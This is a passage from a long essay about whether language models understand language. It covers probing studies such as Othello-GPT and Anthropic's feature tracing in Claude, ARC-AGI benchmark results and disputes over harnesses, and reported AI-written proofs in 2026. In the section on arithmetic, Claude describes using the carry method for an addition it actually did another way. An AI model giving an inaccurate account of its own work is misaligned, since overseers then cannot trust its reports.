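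In *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, Patel and Pavlick (2022) tested something close to the second half on GPT-3 itself, though they had to rely on prompts. For directions, a prompt contained small grids of zeros with a single 1, each labelled by the position of the 1, such as "north" or "east". GPT-3 then had to label grids for directions missing from the examples, such as south. For colours, the prompt paired names with the three numbers that specify a colour on a screen. It included the main colours and many shades of one colour, such as red, and the test used colours from elsewhere in the range.

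GPT-3 might simply have seen tables of colour codes on the web. To rule this out, Patel and Pavlick rotated the whole colour space, so that every name had a wrong code but all the relations between colours stayed the same. They rotated the compass in the same way and swapped pairs such as left and right. As a further comparison, they assigned the names at random, which destroyed the relations too. The table gives the share of unseen words for which one of GPT-3's three likeliest answers was right:

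| | Original | Rotated or swapped | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left, right, up, down, top, bottom | 64% | 65% | 21% |
| Compass directions | 60% | 61% | 9% |
| Colours | 34% | 36% | 13% |

The rotation made almost no difference, which is strong evidence against memorised codes. GPT-2 models did much worse. The scores overstate GPT-3's ability somewhat, because three different random guesses from six spatial words would include the right one half the time, and "red" counted as correct for "deep tuscan red". With only one answer allowed, GPT-3 scored between 23% and 30%. The colour result is still impressive, since there were 367 names to choose from.

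This experiment is consistent with the claim that GPT-3 learned only relations between words, but it shows how much those relations can contain. If the relations between colour words have the same structure as the relations between colours, a handful of examples is enough to connect the words to the colours. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) reports similar matches between language models and computer vision models, with closer matches in larger models.

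### Othello-GPT

The best-known evidence that next-token prediction can produce a model of something outside the text comes from the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. Whether a move is legal therefore depends on the discs' current colours, which may have changed several times.

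In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small network of GPT's design, Othello-GPT, on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. They gave it only the sequence of squares played, with each of the 60 playable squares represented by an arbitrary token, without the rules, the colours or any indication that there was a board. It learned to predict a legal move in all but 0.01% of positions. It had not just memorised games, since a version trained without the quarter of possible games that begin with one of the four opening moves still had an error rate of only 0.02% on the full range of games.

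The team then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes, which only add up weighted numbers, were wrong at least 20% of the time. A slightly more complex probe was wrong only 1.7% of the time, compared with about 26% on an untrained network. For the intervention, they changed the network's record of one square and compared its new predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The new predictions contained an average of 0.12 errors per position, counting both missing and illegal moves, whereas the original predictions would have contained 2.68. The method worked equally well for boards that could never arise in a real game, which could not have been in the network's training data.

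*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the analogy of a listener who hears a stream of game moves, almost all of them legal, and then finds two kinds of seed laid out in a grid that matches the game in progress. In this analogy, the intervention corresponds to moving one seed and checking whether the next move changes accordingly.

The need for a more complex probe was a weakness, because such a probe might have computed part of the board state itself. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) removed most of this doubt. It found that Othello-GPT records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent, not whether it is black or white, and a linear probe can easily read the board in this form. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* describes how equally simple changes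 to the model's activations alter its predicted moves. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that a linear probe succeeds even on a single-layer version of the model.

Othello is an unusually favourable case, however, because the list of moves determines the board and a legal game contains no lies, jokes or omissions. Text about the real world describes it much less completely.

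### Intermediate steps in Claude

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) studied the company's commercial chatbot Claude 3.5 Haiku. Individual neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so the team trained a substitute network that approximately reproduces the model's activity with 30 million "features", many of which respond to one recognisable concept, such as Texas. The team traced which features influenced which others for a given prompt, and tested the resulting explanation by changing those features in the original model.

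In one test, the team prompted Claude for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with others for "capital" to produce "Austin". Part of Claude's activity also linked "Dallas" directly to "Austin". When the team suppressed the Texas features and activated the ones for California, Claude produced "Sacramento". The prompt didn't mention Texas, so the intermediate step through Texas can't be a relation between words in the prompt alone.

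Claude also prepared rhymes in advance. In one couplet, the first line ends with "grab it" and Claude's second line ends with "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break. Suppressing "rabbit" there changed both the rhyme and the words leading up to it. In 25 other poems, the team activated features for a different final word, and Claude ended the line with that word 70% of the time. LeCun had said that language models could plan only in a very primitive form, if at all. These plans covered only a single line of verse, but they show that a program can produce one token at a time and still prepare for a later one.

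The team also asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of 27 features they identified as multilingual, 20 were active for all three prompts. When they replaced the features for "small" with ones for "hot", taken from an English prompt, Claude gave the opposite of "hot" in the language of the prompt. According to Anthropic, the proportion of features shared between languages is more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model. A concept that works the same way in three languages is hard to describe as a correlation between particular words.

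Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that their method gave satisfying explanations for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that they chose to publish successes. They found planned rhymes in about half the poems. Their diagrams also leave out most of what happens in the network. The experiments show that such mechanisms exist, but not how common they are. Since Anthropic trained Claude on people's preferences as well as on text, the results cannot settle what a model could learn from text alone.

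### Arithmetic by rules of thumb

Researchers using the same methods have also found mechanisms that look less like understanding. When Claude adds 36 and 59, one group of features estimates the sum at around 92, while another computes its last digit, 5, from the final digits 6 and 9. Together they give 95. When the team asked Claude how it had got the answer, it described the school method of carrying the one, which it had not used.

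In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues found a similar patchwork in four other models. In Llama 3 8B, one neuron responds to subtractions whose answer lies between 150 and 180. For 226 − 68, it slightly raises the probability of every number in that range. Other neurons respond to other patterns, and 158 becomes the most likely answer because many of them raise its probability. About 200 neurons (1.5%) in each of the middle and later layers were enough to explain most of the model's correct answers. The team matched 91% of the most important neurons to a simple rule of this kind.

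They called this a "bag of heuristics", and concluded that the models neither follow a general method for arithmetic nor remember the answers, which counts against both of the simplest views. A bag of rules can correctly answer sums the model has never seen, but unlike a proper algorithm, it may fail where the rules become sparse. That may be part of the reason GPT-3 was so much worse at five-digit sums than at three-digit ones, though nobody could look inside it to check. Some of Claude's rules are also surprisingly general. The feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 also helped it predict the year of a journal article from the volume number.

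### Good predictions from a bad map

The most serious counter-evidence concerns models that predict well but seem to have the wrong picture of the world. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) point out in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* that making legal moves in a game is weak evidence of having an accurate picture of it. In a game where players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, a program that picks a column at random and keeps no record of the board will make a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full.

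Vafa and colleagues trained models on routes through Manhattan, a network of 4,580 intersections. Each route gave a starting point, a destination and a series of turns such as "north" or "southwest". They trained one model on shortest routes, another on shortest routes with some variation, and a third on random wandering. Nearly all the models' predicted turns were legal, and the first model found the true shortest route 97% of the time. But the map the team reconstructed from the third model's routes included streets that ran in impossible directions or passed over other streets.

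They then forced the models to take detours. With a 1% chance of a random detour at each turn, the share of valid routes from the shortest-route model fell from 99% to 69%, and with a 10% chance, to 8%. The model trained on wandering routes still produced valid routes 74% of the time when three turns in four were detours.

The same tests gave mixed results for Othello. The model trained on random games passed, but one trained on championship games often failed to treat two openings that led to the same board as equivalent, and it broke down as soon as the team introduced unexpected moves. GPT-4 solved all of a set of small seating puzzles when it had every clue. But when two different sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it often accepted different further statements depending on which set it was given.

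Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, extended the criticism to physics. They trained a model that predicted planetary orbits very accurately, then tested how it extrapolated from a small amount of information about the forces involved. Its predictions implied a nonsensical law of force instead of Newton's, so it had predicted the orbits without the right theory, as astronomers with an earth-centred system once did.

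### The taxi model reopened

Vafa's team had inferred the Manhattan model's map mainly from its routes. In *World Modeling in Transformers* (September 2026), Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas looked for a map inside the model trained on random wandering and found a good one. For 99.6% of intersections, they could tell from the network's activity at least 90% of the time that the taxi was there. Another probe, given a legal move and an intersection it had not trained on, identified the correct next intersection 89% of the time.

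They also changed the taxi's recorded position to another intersection one move from the destination. In 93% of 200 trials, the model chose the right move for the new position. It never did so without the change, and inserting a random intersection worked only 8% of the time. A separate part of the network tracked the direction of the destination. When the team disabled it, the model still made legal moves but had great difficulty reaching distant places.

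The routes implied such a bad map because the network can confuse the taxi's true position with another. It stores 4,516 intersections in 1,600 dimensions, so their representations overlap, and the signal for the true position weakens on long, unfamiliar routes. When the network confuses two intersections, it makes a move that would be legal at the wrong one. That move is often legal at the true position too, because the network stores intersections with the same legal moves close together. When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the signal for the true position after every move, the share of routes with an illegal turn fell from 8.5% to 2.7%, and success on a difficult detour test rose from 63% to 72%.

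This is the strongest reply so far to the claim that bad behaviour reveals a bad internal model, but it holds for only one of the three taxi models. In the model trained on shortest routes, the position test worked for just 12.7% of intersections. That model produced the most impressive routes, but it had a compass and no decent map. The third model had a good map but was still unreliable, as more than a quarter of its detour attempts failed after the repair. Beckmann and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Michael Lepori and others in which language models formed representations from a prompt and then sometimes failed to use them.

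### Structure without intent

A sceptic can accept all these results and still deny that the models understand language. Bender and Koller define meaning by communicative intent. Othello-GPT represents the board, but it has no intent to communicate, and the moves of a random game express none that it could recover. Bender and Koller had already granted in 2020 that models could have internal structure, so more accurate internal maps and boards don't undermine their argument.

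Other definitions lead to a different conclusion, and probing a model cannot settle which definition is right. Beckmann and colleagues take two conditions from the philosophical literature on representation: the internal structure should match the structure of the thing represented, and the system should use this match. They think the taxi model meets both. Piantadosi and Hill locate meaning largely in the relations between concepts, so features such as those for Texas and "opposite" are close to the kind of evidence they had asked for.

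Experiments could still narrow the dispute. Researchers could probe a model for a representation of what a speaker wants, as Li, Nye and Andreas probed for the contents of beakers, and then change that representation to see whether the reply changes. If the reply did change, Bender and Koller would have to explain why the model had not recovered the speaker's intent, which they say understanding requires.

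Taken literally, the narrower claim that training on sequences of symbols can produce only correlations between those symbols is false. Othello-GPT trained only on lists of squares, but it computed a board that appeared nowhere in its training data and used that board to choose moves. The conclusion is less certain for GPT-3, because the best direct evidence comes from Patel and Pavlick's prompts. But one cannot infer from how OpenAI trained GPT-3 that it represented only words.

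The taxi models raise a more practical problem for forecasting general intelligence than the definition of meaning does. Two of them gave nearly perfect directions on ordinary routes without a good map, so a model can score well on familiar tasks and still have a weakness that appears only when something unexpected happens.

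## Chollet's puzzles after GPT-3 (2020–2026)

Chollet designed his puzzles to expose this kind of weakness. GPT-3 solved none of them, and much larger language models did little better for four years. By November 2026 the best models scored almost 100% on the original test, about 96% on its first successor, and almost 100% on the second, which is interactive. Whether these scores show intelligence in Chollet's sense depends partly on what the models had learned before the test.

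### ARC-AGI-1: four slow years, then o3

According to ARC Prize, GPT-4 scored near 0% on the 2019 test, now called ARC-AGI-1, and its successor GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024. Brute-force programs like the winner of the 2020 contest did better and dominated the contests for about three years.

Neural networks caught up during the 2024 contest, when the best score rose from 33% to 55.5%. The main advance was test-time training, in which a program uses the examples in each new puzzle to adjust the network's parameters before answering it.

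In December 2024 ARC Prize tested a preview of OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, meaning a language model that its developer has trained by reinforcement learning to work through problems at length before answering. It attempted 100 hidden puzzles with two budgets:

| | Smaller budget | Larger budget |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per puzzle | 6 | 1,024 |
| Score | 75.7% | 87.5% |
| Cost per puzzle (revised estimate) | $26 | $4,560 |
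| Tokens per puzzle | 335,000 | 57 million |
| Time per puzzle | 1.3 minutes | 13.8 minutes |

With the larger budget, o3 wrote the equivalent of about 43 million words for each puzzle. ARC Prize had paid people about $5 a puzzle.

GPT-3 had to produce the answer grid immediately after reading the examples. A reasoning model can first write out a possible rule, test it against the examples, and try another if it fails. Chollet compared an ordinary language model to a store of millions of small programs, from which a prompt fetches one to run. In his view, such a model could not combine stored programs into a new one for a task that needed it, but o3 could. He guessed that o3 searched through many possible lines of reasoning, with a second model evaluating how promising each was, though he stressed that outsiders could only speculate.

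Chollet called the result a genuine breakthrough and wrote that people would have to revise their intuitions about AI. He did not think o3 was AGI, because it still failed some very easy puzzles, including about 9% of the public set on the larger budget. He also saw two weaknesses in its design. Its "programs" were sentences, so it could not check them by running them like code, and it had learned to write them from reasoning that people had supplied.

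Chollet took o3's result as proof that scaling alone had been the wrong approach, writing, "You couldn't throw more compute at GPT-4 and get these results." The scores of GPT-4 and GPT-4o support this claim. But he went too far in adding that "architecture is everything", since by his own account o3 still had a language model at its core. OpenAI had also trained the tested version on 75% of the public practice puzzles, so some of the gain may have come from familiarity with the format. ARC Prize had no version without this training to compare it with.

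### ARC-AGI-2: longer chains of rules

ARC Prize released a harder version, ARC-AGI-2, in March 2025. It keeps the coloured grids, the handful of examples and the two attempts, but its puzzles combine more rules. A solver may have to apply several rules in sequence, or work out that a shape in the grid stands for an instruction. The average puzzle takes a person about five minutes, compared with 30 seconds in the first version. More than 400 untrained people took part in the trials, and ARC Prize kept only puzzles that at least two of them had solved.

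Chollet had expected the new puzzles to hold o3 below 30%. By December 2025 the best systems had passed that level, as ARC Prize (2025) and TechTalks' *Beyond raw intelligence* (2025) report:

| System | Score on hidden puzzles | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| NVARC, winner of the 2025 contest | 24% | $0.20 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31% | $0.81 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | $2.20 |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think | 45% | $77 |
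| Gemini 3 Pro with software by Poetiq | 54% | $31 |

Poetiq, a small AI company, used Gemini without changing its parameters. Its software ran what ARC Prize calls a refinement loop, in which the model proposes a solution, the software checks it against the examples, and the model revises it in response to the errors. Checking is easy because a rule that fails to reproduce the examples must be wrong.

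GPT-5.5 scored 85% in April 2026. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 92.5% for GPT-5.6 in July and 95.8% for GPT-6.2 in November.

The contest has stricter conditions. Entrants' programs run without internet access, so they cannot use a commercial model, and entrants must publish their code to win a prize. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25% in the results announced on 4 December, compared with 24.03% for the previous year's winner. Three other teams passed the 85% target. Solving these puzzles therefore no longer requires access to the largest companies' models.

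High scores on ARC-AGI-2 may overstate how well a system handles new problems. When ARC Prize tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, the prompt contained only grids of numbers and did not mention ARC. The model's reasoning still referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours ARC's designers assigned to those numbers. Its training data evidently included a good deal of ARC material.

The hidden puzzles were still secret, so the model could not have memorised their answers. But the hidden and public puzzles are similar in kind. ARC Prize's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes how a developer could exploit this by having a model invent and solve more puzzles of the same type, keeping the solutions that pass a check, and training the model on the reasoning. After millions of these puzzles, few hidden ones would be very unlike anything the model had practised. ARC Prize believes something like this has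 happened, deliberately or not, but does not know how much it helped.

### ARC-AGI-3: games without instructions

The third version, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with 135 small computer games. Each shows a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. The player has at most five keys, an undo button and the ability to click on a cell. The player isn't told what the keys do or how to win, and so has to experiment, work out the rules and the goal, and then plan. The game waits for each move, so reflexes don't matter.

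The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols. The first level of each game is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine what the player has learned. Ten members of the public tried each game, and ARC Prize kept it only if at least two of them completed every level without training. To limit the value of practice, the 110 hidden games are harder than the 25 public ones and mostly work differently.

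A player's score depends on how many actions it takes. If *h* is the number that a typical successful person needed for a level and *a* is the number the machine needed, then

level score = (*h* / *a*)²

A machine that takes 20 actions where a person took 10 scores 25%, and one that takes 50 scores 4%. ARC Prize stops the attempt at five times the human's number of actions. Using fewer actions than the human earns a small bonus, but the score for a game can't exceed 100%.

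Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1 and the last a weight of 5, out of a total of 15. A machine that finishes the first three levels with twice as many actions as a person, and then gets stuck, scores 25% × 6/15, or 10%.

This penalises random guessing and rewards learning from few observations, which is closer to Chollet's definition than a count of right answers. However, only actions in the game count, so a model may write any amount of reasoning between moves without losing points.

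When ARC-AGI-3 launched, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.50%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.40%, GPT-5.4 0.20% and Grok 4.20 0.10%. GPT-5.5, which had just scored 85% on ARC-AGI-2, got 0.43%. ARC Prize examined 160 recorded attempts by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 to find out why, in *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*.

The models often identified what a key did but not what it was for. In one game, the player has to turn a bucket and dip it in paint to copy a target pattern. By its sixth action, Opus had identified both the turning and the dipping, but it never combined them into a plan. Both models also misidentified the games as familiar ones, such as Tetris or Breakout, and wasted moves on rules that did not apply.

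Even finishing a level could reinforce a mistake. In another game, Opus completed the first level in 37 actions on the false assumption that a click teleported its character. The error didn't matter there, but Opus kept the same assumption on the second level and made no progress. These mistakes fit the old complaint that language models match a new task to something in their training data. They also resemble those of the taxi model, which gave good directions until it had to take a detour.

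### The dispute over harnesses

Scores rose quickly in the summer. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol got 7.8% and Claude Opus 5 got 30.2%. OpenAI then argued that the test had put its model at a disadvantage because of the harness, the software that feeds a model its inputs, keeps its notes and carries out its actions.

ARC Prize had used a very plain harness because its staff worried that developers would put their own understanding of the games into the software, much as Chollet had complained that programmers put their knowledge of chess into chess programs. They had some evidence. On one public game, a harness built by researchers at Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1%. On another game, which the researchers had not seen when they built the harness, Opus scored 0% with or without it.

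OpenAI objected to two features of the standard harness in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The Chinese news site 凤凰网 describes them in *OpenAI两项改进让GPT-5.6 Sol在AI基准ARC-AGI-3上提分188%* (2026). The harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model could see its past actions and any short notes it had left, but not its reasons for acting. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI kept the reasoning and had the model summarise older material instead. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with a sixth of the output.

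Chollet largely accepted the point. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he doesn't allow software that is built for the test or contains knowledge of its format, but considers general settings that a company offers to all its customers fair. ARC Prize now also publishes results with a "provider adapter", which preserves a model's reasoning between moves and condenses long histories.

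The difference was large for GPT-6 Astra, which ARC Prize tested in September. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, it scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the adapter, and it used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. The adapter run cost about $19,000 for the 55 games. Later models show similar gaps:

| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
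|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |

The adapter mattered a great deal to GPT-6 Astra's score, but only a much better model could make such good use of it. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) is mostly wrong to conclude from the first row that the harness produced the score. OpenAI had given GPT-5.6 Sol the same two kinds of help, and it scored only 38.3% on the easier public games. With the standard harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the hidden games and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%.

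The adapter also makes the comparison with people fairer, because human players remember their earlier moves. The standard score is still useful to a buyer because it measures how well a model performs when it can carry only its own notes from one move to the next.

Scores achieved with custom software deserve more suspicion. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness called Schema that has a model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what has happened so far, and plan with it. Using Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, Schema scored 99% on the public games. Zeng and colleagues used the stronger model to rerun games with low scores and kept the better result. ARC Prize does not accept scores on the public games as evidence of progress. To show why, it released a program that gets 100% by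 replaying recorded human moves.

Still, the idea behind Schema seems good, because GPT-6 Astra did something similar without being told to. ARC Prize found that the model wrote down the rules of a game as logical statements and invented its own shorthand to track the state of play. Chollet suggested in 2020 that developers add explicit reasoning programs to language models, but he presumably did not expect the models to write the programs themselves.

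### Has learning become efficient?

Chollet was right in 2020 about models trained only to predict text. GPT-4o was far larger and better than GPT-3 and still solved only one puzzle in twenty. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that even the language models of March 2026 do poorly on the first version of the test if they have to answer without reasoning or further training. Every system that succeeded reasoned at length about each new puzzle, searched through possible solutions or adjusted its parameters.

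GPT-3's zero on Chollet's puzzles was much weaker evidence that general intelligence was far off. Developers added the missing ability to language models within about four years, without having to replace them. o3 would have badly surprised anyone who read the zero as a sign that the whole approach had failed.

It is harder to say whether the new systems are intelligent by Chollet's definition. His formula divides by priors (the share of a solution that a system already holds) plus experience (the share it picks up while learning). ARC-AGI-3 measures something close to experience by counting actions, but it doesn't measure priors.

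In an invented example, a person starts with 30% of what a new game requires and learns another 20% by playing, while a model starts with 70% and learns 10%. The totals are 50% and 80%, so if everything else is equal, the person is 1.6 times as intelligent by Chollet's formula. The model would probably still finish in fewer moves, because it had less to learn. A model that beats the median person on 96% of levels could therefore still be a less efficient learner in Chollet's sense.

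It doesn't follow that the model must be one. The formula penalizes only knowledge that helps with the task, so practice on thousands of similar games would count heavily against the model, but the millions of facts about history and chemistry in its training don't. ARC Prize tries to discount systems that developers have prepared for the test, but it cannot inspect the companies' training data. GPT-6 Astra clearly learns unfamiliar rules quickly once the game begins, but it is unknown how much of that speed comes from earlier practice OpenAI gave it.

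Some researchers have instead tried to solve the puzzles with as little prior training as possible. Chollet and colleagues describe CompressARC, a network with only 76,000 parameters that starts with random weights for each puzzle and trains only on that puzzle. It solved 20% of ARC-AGI-1's evaluation puzzles. The Tiny Recursive Model, with 7 million parameters, scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, got nearly the same results with a small network trained from scratch in an hour and a half on only about a thousand puzzles. By late 2026, a network with 76 million parameters, also trained from scratch, had reached 35.69% on ARC-AGI-2's public leaderboard.

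A program can solve some of the puzzles without a neural network. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, by Case and Danger, describes one that looks for the shortest rule that accounts for the examples. It solved 13.33% of ARC-AGI-2's public puzzles, using about 30 seconds of processor time per puzzle.

On grid puzzles alone, such systems might score higher than GPT-6 by Chollet's formula because they achieve so much with so little experience, although their designers' assumptions about grids also count as priors. But they can do nothing else, so GPT-6 would be far ahead over a wider range of tasks. The formula scores a system only on a chosen set of tasks, and much of the disagreement about whether these machines are intelligent is about which tasks to choose.

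ARC Prize defines AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. A perfect score on 55 puzzle games, with efficiency measured only in moves, is far from enough to show that a system meets this definition.

### What Chollet thinks is still missing

In January 2026 Chollet and colleagues wrote that reasoning models could reliably automate work, provided that their training covered the subject and there was a way to check the answer. They argued that human reasoning does not depend on knowledge in this way, and that AGI needed new ideas, including a method of separating reasoning from knowledge.

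*ARC-AGI-3*, which lists Chollet as the test's designer, repeated the argument that spring. It added that we were still far from being able to build machines that adapt very efficiently and produce "paradigm-shifting innovation".

The contrast with people seems exaggerated. A chess master reasons better about chess than about contract law, and few people reason well about subjects they have never studied. The first scores on ARC-AGI-3 showed that people coped better than the models of early 2026 when nothing they knew quite fit the problem. But models had closed that gap on the benchmark's games by September, with no public sign that developers had separated reasoning from knowledge.

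By December ARC Prize had shifted its emphasis to invention. Faisal reports that its staff say AI works exhaustively through open problems once someone has stated them formally, and that they cite the AI proofs concerning the Riemann hypothesis and the Navier–Stokes equations. Mathematics meets both of Chollet's conditions unusually well, since models have been trained on a great deal of it and a computer can check a proof. ARC-AGI-4, planned for early 2027, is meant to test the "invention gap", ARC Prize's term for the difference between applying known ideas and creating new ones.

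ARC Prize acknowledges that the gap it measures keeps changing. A new test that people pass and machines fail shows that machines lack some ability, but it is little guide to how long that ability will take to build. Machines took five years to pass 85% on the first version, 13 months on the second and less than six months on the third.

In 2024 Chollet wrote that AGI will have arrived when nobody can devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. The visual questions in *Humanity's First Exam* suggest that people can still devise such tasks. But most people find invention hard too, so if ARC-AGI-4 tests for really new ideas, it may no longer be a test ordinary people can pass.

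## Later systems and the critics' later positions (2022–2026)

Chollet credited o3's success on his puzzles to new ideas rather than scale. LeCun and Marcus had also said that language models needed something besides scale. Whether later systems support or undermine these critics' views depends on what developers added to GPT-3's method and whether the result is still the same approach.

### What developers added

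The leading systems of 2026 begin as GPT-3 did, with a network that learns to predict the next token of a huge amount of text. The networks, the training data and the computing budgets are all much larger. Developers have also added several things:

- Training on human feedback: people rank several answers to the same request, a second network learns to predict the rankings, and further training makes the model favour answers that the second network scores highly.
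- Written-out reasoning: the model writes intermediate steps before its answer, and each step becomes part of the text from which it predicts the next one.
- Reinforcement learning on checkable problems: the model attempts a mathematical or programming problem many times, a program checks each attempt, and training makes the choices in the successful attempts more likely.
- Images: part of the network turns a picture into lists of numbers, which the model processes alongside its tokens.
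- Tools: the model writes a command, such as a web search or a piece of code, and the harness runs it and adds the result to the model's text.
- Agents: the harness lets the model go on acting and reading the results, sometimes for hours, until it finishes a task.

OpenAI applied human feedback to GPT-3 in early 2022 and released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024.

### Scaling or a different approach?

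There is a good case that these systems are the scaled-up language models that the sceptics dismissed. A single network still generates the reasoning, selects the tools and determines when the work is finished. It usually produces one token at a time, which LeCun said in 2024 would keep such models from reaching superhuman intelligence. Reinforcement learning adjusts the parameters already set by text prediction and adds no separate part for logic or planning. OpenAI's GPT-3 paper had also proposed most of this.

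There is also a good case that the approach has changed. Training by reward gives a model a goal other than imitating text. Images connect words to something outside language, and Bender and Koller had accepted that such data might let a system learn meaning. Tools let a model act and receive the results.

Marcus relies mostly on the tools. He has long recommended neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with programs that apply explicit rules to symbols, as a calculator does. In *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI*, Marcus (2025) declared that the approach had been proved right. He made the same claim about Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, in *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM* in April 2026. Part of Claude Code's harness was a conventional program with 486 branch points, nested 12 levels deep. He thinks this program, rather than scaling,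 made Claude Code better.

His description of the program may be accurate, but it doesn't show that the rules caused the improvement. AI Dungeon was also a conventional program wrapped around GPT-3, and nobody thought it made GPT-3 reason well. To tell how much each part contributed, one has to change one and keep the other. GPT-3 could have used Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a mathematical proof, because it already existed in 2020. But GPT-3 would presumably have proved very little, since it got most five-digit sums wrong. The models of 2026 would still write proofs without Lean, but few people would trust a very long one. So the symbolic part matters a good deal, but most of the improvement since 2020 seems to have come from the network.

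If the additions count as scaling, then scaling has achieved much more than LeCun expected, though it has not clearly produced general intelligence. If they count as a different approach, he was right that larger text predictors would not be enough. But he can't easily use this defence, because he doesn't regard reasoning models and agents as the "completely different approach" he meant, and has started a company to build something else.

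Marcus accepts the second reading. He denies that he sees the companies' use of harnesses and symbolic tools as a failure, and says he has supported such tools for 30 years. If current systems are the hybrids he recommended, their rapid progress suggests that his approach works, and perhaps that AGI is closer than he thinks. But he told Communications of the ACM that combining the two kinds of system "won't be sufficient" for a machine that can observe something and work out how it operates.

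### Mathematics and software in late 2026

On 23 November 2026 Anthropic released an AI-written proof of VP ≠ VNP, and OpenAI released another later that day. The computer scientist Leslie Valiant conjectured this in the late 1970s. The conjecture concerns two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers. If the first row is *a*, *b* and the second is *c*, *d*, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. For a table with *n* rows, each quantity has *n*! terms, far too many to add one by one when *n* is large. The minus signs in the determinant allow a shortcut, so the number of additions and multiplications grows only as a fixed power of *n*. Valiant conjectured that the permanent has no such shortcut.

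Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, explains what the models proved. By Anthropic's result, the number of steps needed for the permanent is at least about

exp(*k* (ln *n*)^(4/3)) = *n*^(*k* (ln *n*)^(1/3))

where *k* is a positive constant. The exponent on the right keeps growing with *n*, so the number of steps eventually exceeds *n*², *n*³ and every other fixed power. OpenAI's bound is slightly weaker. The best known method takes about 2^*n* steps, so nobody knows the true cost.

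Both proofs apparently compress a computation and then use diagonalisation, an old way of constructing something that differs from every item on a list. Neither uses Geometric Complexity Theory, a research programme on a closely related question. The companies also published Lean versions of the proofs.

OpenAI followed this with a result on multiplying two *n* by *n* matrices. The fastest possible method takes roughly *n*^*ω* steps, and many researchers believed that *ω* was 2. An OpenAI model proved that it is exactly 9/4. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, was most surprised that a model could prove *ω* is above 2 at all, because he had never expected this to be much easier than proving P ≠ NP, the most famous open problem in his field.

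Three days before the VP ≠ VNP proofs, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture closely tied to how primes are distributed. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, which Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, thinks is probably more Lean than people have ever written. Williams also reports that independent mathematicians confirmed every step with several checking programs. Aaronson announced the news under the title *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). After some readers accused him of belittling the models, he explained that he was joking about the parrots.

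The length of software tasks that models can do has changed in a similar way. The research organisation METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task at which it succeeds half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. akimakimov, in *AGI Progress Journal*, gives 394 minutes for GPT-5.2 and 870 minutes (14.5 hours, or nearly two working days) for Claude Opus 4.6, which came 56 days later, in early 2026. Such estimates are rough because METR has few tasks this long, and an employer who delegates tasks of this length should expect about half to fail. Still, a model can't complete such tasks without noticing and repairing many of its own errors, which LeCun's formula for compounding errors does not allow for.

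### Ordinary work

It is harder to measure how well models do ordinary work. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job*, an essay that predates these proofs, describes one attempt. Its author picked tasks from their own job that should be relatively difficult for AI because they need long-range planning, creativity or taste. They spent 30 to 60 minutes on each trying to get models to do it unaided, looked at where the models fell short, and forecast when the models' work would be good enough to use.

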